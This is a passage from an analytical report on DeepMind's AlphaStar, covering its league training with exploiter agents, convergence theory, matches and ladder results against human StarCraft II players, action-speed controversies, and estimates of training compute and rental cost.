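| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced strong agents fastest, and fictitious self-play (FSP) was by far the slowest. Adding prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) to self-play gained only 21 Elo points, but it mostly stopped agents from forgetting how to beat earlier versions of themselves.

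The experiment was probably too short to show the full effect of forgetting. AlphaStar freezes a copy of each main agent every two billion steps. If DeepMind used that schedule here, each agent had only about five past versions that it could forget how to beat. FSP might also have caught up somewhat with more time.

### Main agents and exploiters

PFSP can prepare an agent only for strategies that are already in the league, so the league includes exploiters to find strategies that the main agents and their old copies have never tried. DeepMind compares exploiters to practice partners who try to expose a friend's flaws rather than beat everybody.

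The full league trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. This pseudocode gives the rules for choosing an opponent, slightly simplified:

```
main agent:
    50%: PFSP over all frozen players, using f_hard
    35%: a current main agent (self-play)
    15%: if past main exploiters or forgotten copies still win:
             PFSP over those players, using f_hard
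         otherwise:
             a current main agent

main exploiter:
    target = a randomly chosen current main agent
    if win rate against target is below 20%:
        PFSP over frozen copies of main agents, using f_var
    otherwise:
        target

league exploiter:
    PFSP over all frozen players, using f_hard
```

The 15% branch matches the agent against main exploiters that still do well against it and old copies of main agents that it can no longer beat. An agent's newest copies are naturally the hardest for it to beat, so losing to a copy doesn't by itself show forgetting. A better sign is an old copy that has become harder to beat than a newer one. DI-engine includes a function, currently switched off, that ignores a run of recent copies if each is harder to beat than the one before it.

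When the main exploiter is losing badly to the current main agents, it practises against older, weaker versions of them until it has a reasonable chance of beating the current ones. Vinyals and colleagues give the 20% threshold and say that exploiters use this curriculum "half of the time", while Liu and colleagues use a 10% threshold without that condition.

The roles also differ in when an agent adds a frozen copy of itself to the league and whether it then starts again.

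| Role | When it adds a copy | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Every 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps | Continues; it never resets |
| Main exploiter | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps | Always resets to the supervised policy |
| League exploiter | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> steps | Resets with a probability of 25% |

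At about 50,000 steps per second, two billion steps take roughly 11 hours, so a main agent could add as many as 95 copies of itself to the league in 44 days. If every agent ran at that speed and reached its time limit, the league would produce about 1,000 players. DeepMind reports almost 900, which would be consistent with slightly slower training.

Resetting erases an exploiter's last attack so that it searches for a different one. Main agents never reset because they have to accumulate defences against all the attacks. An exploiter that hits its time limit before reaching the 70% win rate still adds a copy of itself to the league, since the copy may contain a partly successful idea. A main exploiter then resets and searches for another attack.

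In a hypothetical case, a main exploiter discovers that the Protoss main agent reacts badly to an early attack with hidden buildings. Once the exploiter beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, the league saves a frozen copy of it. The main agents often lose to that copy, so f<sub>hard</sub> makes it a frequent opponent until they learn a defence. Meanwhile, the exploiter returns to the supervised policy and searches for another weakness.

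League exploiters look for a strategy that no player in the league, including the other exploiters, can counter. They do not need to be robust, because main exploiters never train against them.

Dividing the work this way has a theoretical basis. Balduzzi and colleagues found that training agents against the opponents they lose to makes a population less varied. In rock-paper-scissors, training rock against paper makes it more like scissors, and training paper against scissors makes it more like rock, so all three converge. In two resource-allocation games, they got better populations by training each agent against opponents it already beat or tied with, so that it developed its strengths.

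f<sub>hard</sub> does the opposite, since it directs a main agent to the opponents it loses to. This is reasonable for an agent that has to become a good all-round player, but a league made up only of such agents would tend to lose variety. Exploiters supply some of it by specialising and starting again. The strategy statistic z, which tells an agent to follow a particular human plan, supplies more.

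AlphaStar also keeps every frozen player as a possible opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker program, uses a league of fixed size, in which the current agent replaces the lowest-rated member if the agent has a higher Elo rating. This uses fewer resources, but in StarCraft it could discard the most useful exploiters. A player with only one attack may have a low rating because it loses to most of the league, yet still beat the main agent. *AlphaExploitem* partly compensates by also training against hand-written weak players and past copies of itself.

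Nine of AlphaStar's twelve agents are exploiters, so they are an obvious place to save money. Song and colleagues left out league exploiters to reduce computation. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) presents a method meant to train exploiters with less data, and *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues) describes exploiters with explicit goals.

### What the exploiters added

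DeepMind tested the value of exploiters by adding one type at a time in the simplified setting. It measured the main agents by Elo and the whole leagues by relative population performance (RPP).

RPP, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, treats a match between two leagues as a game between two coaches. Each coach chooses which player to send without knowing the other's choice, and both choose as well as possible. RPP is the first league's resulting win rate:

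RPP = p<sup>T</sup> M q

M is the table of win rates for each player in the first league against each player in the second. The vectors p and q give the probabilities that the coaches choose each of their players at the Nash equilibrium. An RPP of 50% means the leagues are equally strong.

In the rush table, suppose league A has one player for each of the three plans. If league B has only an economy player, A always sends its rusher and wins 90% of the time, and adding 50 copies of the economy player to B would not change that. If B instead adds a defensive player, A's best choice is to send the rusher one time in seven and the economy player otherwise, which wins 56% of the time. If B then adds a rusher too, A wins only 50% of the time. B has become much harder to exploit, although its economy player is no better.

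DeepMind's results were:

| League | Test Elo of main agents | RPP of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters raised the main agents' Elo by 284 points. On DeepMind's scale, that corresponds to winning 67% to 76% of games against a main agent trained without exploiters, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting conversion formulas is used. Relative population performance (RPP) improved more sharply. A league with only main agents did very poorly against the opposing population, while the full league had an advantage.

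These figures suggest that the league's main benefit is making agents harder to exploit. Self-play alone produced an agent nearly as strong on average as one trained on the mixture with PFSP. The Elo gain from adding exploiters may also come largely from this robustness, because the test opponents included early league exploiters and agents trained to follow unusual strategies. An agent that had practised against exploiters had a clear advantage against them, so the gain might be smaller against more conventional players.

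The rise in RPP also overstates how much the exploiters helped the main agents. RPP measures the whole league, including exploiters when playing one is the best choice. A league can therefore raise its RPP by adding exploiters, even if its main agent learns nothing from them. AlphaStar sent only main agents to play humans, so Elo better reflects how much the exploiters improved the finished program. Vinyals and colleagues also do not name the population they measured the three leagues against, so 6%, 35% and 62% are more useful as a ranking than as absolute values.

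DeepMind did not report how strong the main agents would have become if they had received all the computing power used by the full league. For anyone trying to build a cheaper system, this is the most important missing comparison. Each exploiter is another agent with its own games and hardware. The paper does not make clear whether the limit of 10<sup>10</sup> steps applied to each agent separately. If it did, the full league used several times as much computation as the main agents alone.

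### Three million cycles

After training, DeepMind played the frozen players against one another and looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70% of games. It found about 3,000,000 cycles involving at least one exploiter and about 200 involving only main agents.

The raw counts exaggerate the difference because most of the players were exploiters. If about 250 of the 900 players were main agents, as the freezing schedule suggests, roughly one in 40 groups of three that included an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with about one in 13,000 groups of three main agents. On that estimate, cycles were still around 300 times as common in groups that included an exploiter.

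The cycles are strong evidence that StarCraft II has the non-transitive structure the league is meant to handle. Exploiters found many strategies that beat some opponents decisively and lost decisively to others. The main agents' results were much more transitive, with newer versions consistently beating older ones.

The exploiters may not be what kept the main agents from cycling. Main agents train against their own past copies, so PFSP would discourage cycles among them even in a league without exploiters. In the simplified experiment, the mixture of self-play and PFSP had a minimum win rate of 71% against past versions with no exploiters. The exploiters' more distinctive contribution is to expose main agents to strategies that neither the main agents nor their past copies would play.

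DeepMind also calculated the Nash equilibrium among all the players at different points in training, and it gave most of the probability to recent players. For example, the fortieth copy of one main agent entered the equilibrium when the league created it on day 20 and dropped out five days later, by which time newer players dominated it. If training had been cycling through the same strategies, old players would have kept returning to the equilibrium.

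### What the theory guarantees

Fictitious play and PSRO have convergence proofs for two-player zero-sum games, which include one-on-one StarCraft II. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that PSRO's guarantees do not hold outside this class. However, AlphaStar departs from the conditions of the proofs in several ways, even though StarCraft II is in the class they cover.

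The proofs require accurate best responses. Leslie and Collins allow approximations, but only if the errors shrink over time, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning may fail to find a high-quality response, especially in complex tasks. This is a serious problem in StarCraft, where an agent may never discover how to use aircraft. If aircraft are the only answer to some strategy, that strategy will seem unbeatable within the league. Training can then appear to have converged when the agents have only stopped discovering new strategies.

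The proofs may also hold only with an impractical number of policies. Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player game, but in the worst case it must first add every possible strategy. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that equilibria in many games use relatively few strategies, so a smaller number may be enough. Nobody knows how many strategies StarCraft II requires, or whether the league's 900 players are close to that number.

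The AlphaStar paper gives no convergence proof for PFSP itself. Vinyals and colleagues describe f<sub>hard</sub> as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst-case result, but that worst case covers only players already in the league. Training also penalises AlphaStar's agents for departing from human play, so they do not optimise purely for winning, and even perfect training would not make them exact best responses.

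Finally, fictitious play makes the average of all past strategies converge, but not necessarily the latest one. The version of AlphaStar that DeepMind revealed in January 2019 was closer to this theory. *AlphaStar: An Evolutionary Computation Perspective* (Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius, 2019) explains that this version's final agent was a set of agents from the league's Nash equilibrium. The Grandmaster version used a single main agent for each race. One network can still vary its strategy from game to game, because its policy is random, but no theorem guarantees that it will play each strategy as often as the equilibrium requires.

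The case for the league is therefore empirical. DeepMind reports that main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and takes this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. That is plausible, but some exploiters may have missed a weakness that existed because they ran out of time. Every main exploiter restarts from the supervised policy and has only about 22 hours to find a weakness, and one that starts on day 40 faces main agents that have trained for far longer than those on day 5.

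The main agents beat a steadily increasing share of the 17 strategy-following test agents, which DeepMind kept out of the league. This is better evidence because it shows that the main agents were learning something that carried over to unfamiliar opponents. But DeepMind trained those 17 agents without exploiters and chose their strategies in advance, whereas human opponents could choose their own.

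## How strong AlphaStar was against humans

An early version of DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 10–0 in December 2018. A later version, trained in the full league, reached Grandmaster on Battle.net in 2019. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2018 version had a wider view of the map and looser limits on its speed, and it played only one race on one map.

### The matches against TLO and MaNa

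The 2018 version played Protoss against Protoss on the map Catalyst. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December and, after another week of training, beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 on 19 December. DeepMind kept both results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019.

TLO is a professional Zerg player who prepared by playing about a hundred games as Protoss. Synced (2019) reported that he described his level with that race as "not pro level". MaNa specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players. So only five of AlphaStar's ten wins were against a professional playing his main race.

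DeepMind drew a different agent from the league's Nash equilibrium for each game a player played, so a weakness that MaNa noticed in one game might not exist in the next.

MaNa played an eleventh game during the broadcast, against a prototype that had to move a camera around the map as people do. DeepMind had trained it for only seven days, but it rated above 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, almost as high as agents that had no camera. MaNa won, and during the game he harassed the agent's base with a Warp Prism, a flying transport. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a single Phoenix would have shot it down, but the agent chased it with three Oracles, which cannot shoot at aircraft.

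*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) considers three explanations for the prototype's loss to MaNa: the camera, too little training, and a weakness that all the agents shared and MaNa had finally found. Korzekwa favours the first two. Agents with about as much training as the prototype had lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa. But he doesn't rule out a shared weakness, and one game isn't enough to settle the question.

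### Did AlphaStar win by being faster?

AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM) in these matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, though TLO's figure is a poor comparison because he used rapid-fire hotkeys. AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to react. DeepMind concluded that it had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, but later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

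Critics focused on those bursts. DeepMind had capped the agent at 600 APM over any five seconds, which is 50 actions. Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?* quotes an Ars Technica article saying the cap seemed to let AlphaStar take all 50 in a single second. Boing Boing summarised an essay by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who argued that AlphaStar had picked up "spam clicking" (rapid, useless clicks) from human replays and could not unlearn it. If he was right, an agent capped strictly enough to prevent superhuman bursts would have wasted many of the actions it was allowed on these clicks.

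Korzekwa checked the replays and found that in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's peak speed over five seconds was 495 actions per minute (APM), below MaNa's 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between his workers and his main building without giving either any orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, with actions that mostly needed exact timing.

Korzekwa then measured APM in combat separately in 15 games between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, partly by holding down a key to repeat an order. In combat their peaks were usually 200 to 350, and he could not confidently identify any above 450 once he discounted spam and orders to buildings. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concludes that its speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced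 the match. The exact figures are uncertain because he judged by eye which actions counted as combat and says he is no expert on the game, but moderate errors would not remove the gap.

AlphaStar also had an advantage in precision because it specified units or coordinates directly, while a person has to move a mouse to each unit and sometimes misses. It could see the whole map except areas under fog of war, which made it easier to control several groups of units in different places. DeepMind replied that the agent shifted its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much like TLO and MaNa, but a person has to spend time and actions on each shift.

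The 10–0 result therefore doesn't show how good AlphaStar's decisions were, because an agent with average strategy and superhuman control of its army could have produced the same score.

### The restrictions DeepMind added

For the Battle.net test, DeepMind worked out new limits with professional players and Blizzard.

AlphaStar gets full information only about the part of the map inside a camera view, which it has to move. The camera made the task harder. An imitation-trained agent won 87% of its games against the built-in Elite AI with the camera and 96% without it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar still had some advantages over people. It can select its own units anywhere on the map, and its interface lists things people have to remember or work out, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy. They say that it did not seem to exploit these extra abilities in practice.

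The agent can take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. The earlier limit was 50. The game's actions-per-minute (APM) counter records one agent action as up to three, because selecting a unit, choosing an ability and picking a target can each count.

AlphaStar acts about 110 milliseconds after an observation. It also chooses how long to wait before its next observation, which is 370 milliseconds on average. If an attack begins just after an observation, AlphaStar typically takes almost half a second to respond, and sometimes much longer.

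The published APM figures from the Battle.net games are:

| Race | Player | Average | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 200 | 554 | 755 |
| | Humans | 260 | 789 | 890 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 205 | 537 | 621 |
| | Humans | 234 | 907 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 259 | 823 | 1,192 |
| | Humans | 317 | 1,663 | 4,199 |

AlphaStar is slower on every measure, but the human peaks have the same problem as MaNa's. A rate of 4,199 APM is 70 actions a second, which nobody can produce without holding down a key. Korzekwa's analysis of ladder replays is more informative. In games that players believed were against AlphaStar, he found peaks of no more than 380 APM, which is well within a professional's range, and those peaks were outside combat.

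DeepMind also tested the speed limit in its simplified Protoss setting. The agent's Elo was 1,540 with the normal limit, 1,536 with half that limit and 1,392 with no limit. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an unlimited agent may spend its training refining unit control instead of learning varied strategies. This is good evidence that the final AlphaStar's strength did not depend on using every action it was allowed. It is weaker evidence about the 2018 matches, because the opponents in this experiment were programs, which don't tire or misclick.

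TLO approved the new conditions, but he co-wrote the paper, so his approval is not independent. He found AlphaStar's control excellent but not superhuman, and noticed that it could miss things when he attacked in several places at once. MaNa, whom DeepMind also consulted, thought the restrictions made the games compelling but said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

### The Battle.net test

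DeepMind tested each race's main agent at three points in training, on Blizzard's European server.

| Version | Training | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation only | 30 | 3,699 MMR on average, top 16% |
| Mid | 27 days in the league | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days in the league | 30 | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835 |

The final version ranked above 99.8% of the server's roughly 90,000 ranked players. With all three races, it reached Grandmaster, a league reserved for the top 200 players in each region. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, it won 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other two races, for a total of 61 wins in 90 games.

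Most players agreed to take part, and Battle.net's normal matchmaking chose AlphaStar's opponents from among them. AlphaStar played anonymously on four maps: Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. The ladder had seven maps at the time, but Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used only the four that AlphaStar had trained on. This was a small concession, since human players can also exclude up to three maps.

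AlphaStar lost its anonymity after 50 games of the middle test, when players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays gave further clues, and Korzekwa mentions that the suspected accounts never used control groups, the hotkeys every strong player uses to select units. DeepMind stopped that test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, and spread the final games over several accounts.

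Because of those multiple accounts, DeepMind could not use the rating that Battle.net displayed. It calculated one from Blizzard's win-probability formula. In full, this also takes account of u and u<sub>i</sub>, the uncertainty in the player's rating r and the opponent's rating r<sub>i</sub>:

P(win) = Φ( (r − r<sub>i</sub>) / (400 √(2 + u² + u<sub>i</sub>²)) )

When both uncertainties are at Battle.net's minimum of 0.1, the denominator is 568. A player with a 200-point lead should then win about 64% of games, because 200 / 568 = 0.35 and Φ(0.35) is about 0.64.

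DeepMind rated each agent by finding the rating r that made its results most probable under the formula. An agent that won 18 of 30 games against opponents rated 6,000 would have a rating of about 6,144. With 25 wins, its rating would be about 6,550.

DeepMind tested its rating formula on TLO's latest 200 games and got 6,334, close to his official 6,336. That supports the formula, but AlphaStar's ratings are based on far fewer games. For the agent that won 18 of 30 games, the standard error is about 130 points, so its true rating could easily be 250 points higher or lower. The 213-point gap between AlphaStar's Terran and Zerg agents could therefore be luck. The evidence that AlphaStar plays at a high level is much stronger, because all three agents did well against strong players.

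On these ratings, AlphaStar could compete with professionals but not dominate them. The formula gives its Protoss agent a 46% chance of beating a player with TLO's rating, and its Zerg agent a 19% chance. The 2018 version's 10–0 record made AlphaStar look much stronger. Scientific American reports that the final version often met professionals on the ladder but failed to beat the world's best player, which programs had done in chess and Go.

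### What blind games cannot show

Anonymous games measure how well AlphaStar does against people who play normally. They are a poor way to find its weaknesses, because opponents don't know they are playing a program and rarely face it again.

Suppose an agent wins 65% of its ordinary games but always loses to one unusual rush. If one opponent in 30 tries it, the agent's win rate falls only to 63% and its rating drops by about 30 points. An opponent who knew about the rush could win every game. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

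Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent, who built ROA-Star, watched the replays DeepMind released and report that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. In a cannon rush, a Protoss player secretly builds Photon Cannons, which are defensive turrets, in or beside the opponent's base early in the game. A defender who finds them in time can usually stop the attack. Huang and colleagues say AlphaStar reacted too late because it rarely scouted what its opponent was doing.

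They don't say how many games AlphaStar lost to cannon rushes. They list its Protoss-against-Protoss record against amateurs as 11 wins and 3 losses, so there were at most three such losses if that record covers the games they mean. They were also promoting a rival system. But even one or two such losses matter, because the cannon rush should not have been new to AlphaStar. The strategies of the 17 held-out test agents included it, and the main agents steadily improved against those agents. Beating programs that used the strategy was evidently not enough to prepare AlphaStar for a strong human using it.

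Other observers found different weaknesses. Korzekwa describes suspected AlphaStar accounts trapping themselves inside their own base with buildings, crowding an army into a dangerous bottleneck and sticking with failing tactics. One player in *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019), a Team Liquid discussion, wrote that AlphaStar had problems with walling off a base, dealing with air armies and moving into the late game, and that an informed opponent could exploit them. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that the game was "nowhere near being 'solved'" and that AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it had not encountered.

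Neither DeepMind's paper nor its October 2019 announcement reports a long series against top professionals who knew they were playing AlphaStar, which would have tested its strength. Days after the announcement, visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention in California, could play AlphaStar on computers in the arcade area, according to Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*. They queued to play it and lost, according to the newsletter item *Take That, Humans!*. Those games are weak evidence of how AlphaStar compared with professionals. A forum post claimed, without a source, that Serral, one of the world's best players, beat AlphaStar in a game. DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete.

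### A checklist for rival systems

Seven questions determine how hard a test was. AlphaStar's two versions give different answers to all of them.

| Question | 2018 matches | Battle.net, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Which races? | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
| Which maps? | One | Four |
| What does the agent see? | The whole map at once, except under fog | A movable camera view, with basic data on units elsewhere |
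| How fast can it act? | 50 actions in five seconds | 22 actions in five seconds |
| How strong are the opponents? | One professional on his own race, one on another | Ladder players near its own rating, including professionals |
| How many games? | Five against each professional | 30 per race for the final version |
| Blind or repeated? | Opponents knew, but faced a new agent each game | Blind |

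Opponent strength matters most, because even a perfect record against the built-in AI is little evidence of Master-level play. Races and maps come next, because they affect both the cost of training and the difficulty of the test. A Protoss-only system needs to learn only one of nine match-ups, so AlphaStar's Protoss agent is a better comparison for it than the whole project.

Whether a win over a human reflects good decisions depends on AlphaStar's view of the map and the limit on its action speed. Peak action rate in combat is a more useful measure of speed than the average, which hid AlphaStar's advantage over MaNa. Win rates are also more precise when they come from more games. Over 30 games, a player with a true win rate of 50% can easily win about 35% or 65%.

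Blind and repeated games measure different things, so a thorough evaluation would include both. ROA-Star's test was harder than AlphaStar's in that it played up to 20 games in a row against named professionals, which AlphaStar never did, but easier in that it played only as Protoss against Protoss.

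## What AlphaStar's training cost

Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's hardware in enough detail to estimate the cost of training, though they give no price themselves. The final league ran for 44 days on 384 Google accelerator boards and about 50,000 ordinary processor cores. Renting these at public prices would have cost roughly $4 million to $6 million. This estimate covers only the run that produced the Grandmaster agents, not the earlier research.

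### The machinery behind one agent

Each of the twelve agents had its own copy of the same training system, which Vinyals and colleagues describe. It works as a loop:

1. About 4,200 processor (CPU) cores run 16,000 games of StarCraft II at the same time.
2. When the agent has to act in one of these games, the CPU sends the observation to one of 16 "actor" devices.
3. The actor collects requests from many games, runs them through the neural network together and sends back the actions.
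4. The actor also sends sequences of observations, actions and rewards to a "learner", which uses them to update the network.
5. Every ten seconds, the actors copy the learner's latest weights.

The actors and the learner run on tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed for neural networks. Each agent has 128 TPU cores for choosing actions and another 128 for updating the network. Each learner core works on four sequences at once, so every update uses 512 sequences.

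Collecting the requests matters because TPUs are efficient only when they do a lot of similar arithmetic at once. Each actor device serves about 1,000 games, which can run at different speeds, so a slow game doesn't hold up the rest. The CPUs are "preemptible", meaning the data centre can take them back at short notice. Cloud companies rent out such machines cheaply. The machines suit this job well because losing one should end only the games running on it.

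Further CPU workers play evaluation games to improve the league's win-rate estimates, but DeepMind does not say how many cores they used.

### Cores, chips and boards

DeepMind says that each agent used "32 third-generation tensor processing units". These units are boards, not chips as people often assume. Each board holds four chips with two cores each, so the 256 cores that each agent used for acting and learning fill 32 boards.

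Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared AlphaStar's hardware with their own in *TStarBot-X* and reached the same total of 3,072 cores for AlphaStar's whole league.

| | One agent | Whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Games running at once | 16,000 | 192,000 |
| CPU cores | 4,200 | 50,400 |
| TPU cores choosing actions | 128 | 1,536 |
| TPU cores updating networks | 128 | 1,536 |
| The same TPUs counted as chips | 128 | 1,536 |
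| The same TPUs counted as boards | 32 | 384 |

The usual speed figure, 420 teraFLOP/s, is for a board of four chips. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication, and a teraFLOP/s is a trillion of them per second.) PC Gamer's *How a team of AI researchers took on all comers at StarCraft* quotes Google's chief executive as saying that a pod of these chips exceeds 100 petaflops, or 100,000 teraFLOP/s. A pod has up to 1,024 chips, so each chip runs at about 100 teraFLOP/s, which agrees with the figure for a board. Reading "32 TPUs" as 32 chips would therefore underestimate AlphaStar's computation by a factor of four.

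### How much the agents played

At 50,000 steps per second, one learner processes about 1.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> steps in 44 days. The learner uses each step twice, so the games supplied about 9.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> steps per agent. Han and colleagues make the same adjustment, calculating that each learner core consumed 390 steps per second but received 195 new ones.

Converting steps into game time requires the average length of a step, which was about 0.37 seconds in AlphaStar's games on Battle.net:

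9.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> steps × 0.37 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds ≈ 1,100 years

By this estimate, each agent played for about 1,100 years, or nearly 60 million ten-minute games, and the twelve agents together played for about 13,000 years. A professional who practised ten hours a day for twenty years would accumulate just over eight years of play.

The estimate is rough because DeepMind measured the 0.37 seconds in the final test, and steps may have been shorter or longer in training. A diagram in the *Nature* version of Vinyals and colleagues' paper shows agents requesting a delay of about 200 milliseconds. If training steps were that long, each agent would have played for only about 600 years.

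The agents got so much practice because they played thousands of games at once. Each game ran at about 60% of normal speed. The 16,000 games together produced 25,000 new steps per second, or about 1.6 per game, while real-time play at 0.37 seconds per step produces 2.7.

The preliminary version that beat TLO and MaNa needed much less training. DeepMind ran its league for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent, and each agent experienced "up to 200 years" of play. If those TPUs were also boards, each agent used 224 board-days, and the final agents used about six times as much, at 1,408. At 0.37 seconds per step, the final agents also had between five and six times as much game time. The similar ratios give some support to the 1,100-year estimate, although 200 years was a maximum, not an average.

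The final agents also had more to learn, since each faced all three races instead of only Protoss. If an agent divided its time equally among them, it had about 370 years of practice in each match-up, less than twice the maximum for the preliminary version.

### Total computation

Researchers compare training runs by the total number of operations they perform. For AlphaStar, the calculation is:

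12 agents × 3.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds × 32 boards × 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

The 0.33 is the assumed utilisation, the share of the hardware's top speed that it achieves in practice. Processors spend part of their time waiting for data, so they never reach 100%. According to *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI models, utilisation is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs. That range gives 1.8 to 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The boards could have performed at most 6.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at full speed.

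Epoch AI's database lists AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about half the estimate above. This would require utilisation of only 18% across all 384 boards, or 36% if only the learners' boards count. Either is possible, and the actors' boards may well have had lower utilisation than the learners' because they had to wait for observations from the games. Epoch says its best-supported estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, so the two figures do not conflict.

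Epoch has greatly revised its older compute figures for game-playing systems. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed Epoch's models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and the only game-playing ones were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017. AlphaStar was not on the list, so Epoch evidently had no confirmed figure for it above that threshold. Epoch's database now puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, less than 1/150 of the threshold. A claim that AlphaStar used about as much computation as AlphaGo Zero probably rests on the older AlphaGo Zero figure.

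Another way to estimate computation is to count the network's operations, which Epoch prefers when there is enough information. A simple rule is to count six operations per weight for each training step. With 139 million weights, 1.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> steps and twelve agents, this gives about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the hardware estimate. But the rule works only if the network uses each weight once per step, and AlphaStar applies the same transformer weights to as many as 512 entities and the same pattern detectors all over the map. The count also omits the computation used to choose actions. It is therefore far too low, and the hardware estimate is the better guide.

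An early estimate for the preliminary version was about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly ten times the figure for the much longer final run. It was based on a misunderstanding of the league. DeepMind's graphs showed about 600 agents by the end of the 14 days, but most were frozen copies that needed no learner. The estimate was calculated as if all of them were training on 16 TPUs each and their number had grown steadily to 600, an average of about 300 over the run.

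The estimate is also implausible because training 600 agents at once, on 16 boards each, would have required 38,400 chips, or more than 37 full pods. DeepMind did not say how many agents the preliminary league trained at a time. If it trained twelve at a time, as the final league did, the same method gives about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

### What it would cost to rent

The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) calculates the best-documented price. Google charged $8 an hour for a third-generation TPU, so 384 of them for 44 days would cost $3,244,032. The article calls the units chips at one point, but it also says each has eight cores, which makes them boards. The calculation is correct for the TPUs.

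This estimate leaves out the CPUs that ran the games. Over 44 days, 50,400 cores amount to 53 million core-hours. A reasonable assumption for preemptible cores is one to five cents an hour, which adds $0.5 million to $2.7 million and brings the total to between $3.8 million and $5.9 million.

| Part of the league | Agents | TPUs only | TPUs and CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | $0.27 million | $0.3–0.5 million |
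| All three main agents | 3 | $0.8 million | $0.9–1.5 million |
| One race's main agent and its exploiters | 4 | $1.1 million | $1.3–2.0 million |
| All nine exploiters | 9 | $2.4 million | $2.8–4.4 million |
| Whole league | 12 | $3.2 million | $3.8–5.9 million |

The exploiters account for three-quarters of the training cost. AlphaStar's figures for one race are the fairest comparison for a system that plays only one race, but they are not exact because AlphaStar's Protoss agents also trained against Terran and Zerg agents. A league that played only Protoss against Protoss might need less time.

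The run cost Google less than the public price, which includes a profit margin, because DeepMind and Google's cloud business have the same parent company. At half the public price, the run would have cost $2 million to $3 million, but Google has not published the real figure.

As a rough check, Rahman and colleagues say that 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars or more" at cloud prices in December 2023. AlphaStar's TPUs cost about $1.6 million per 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP if the estimate of 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is right. The two figures are compatible because computation became cheaper in between. Newer AI chips would not have reduced the cost of running the games, because StarCraft II runs on CPUs.

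Much higher estimates probably come from confusing the units. The total would be $13 million at $8 an hour per chip, or $26 million at $8 an hour per core.

### What the estimate leaves out

Irpan (2019), citing DeepMind's broadcast, reports in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* that imitation learning took three days for the preliminary version, which needed a policy for only one race. Nobody can estimate the cost of this stage without knowing the hardware, but three days is short compared with the 44 days of league training.

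**Published experiments.** Each of the 10<sup>10</sup>-step experiments that tested AlphaStar's components would cost about $14,000 in TPU time if run on the hardware used to train one agent. A dozen would cost about $170,000, or 5% of the league's TPU bill. Experiments with exploiters would have cost more because they trained several agents.

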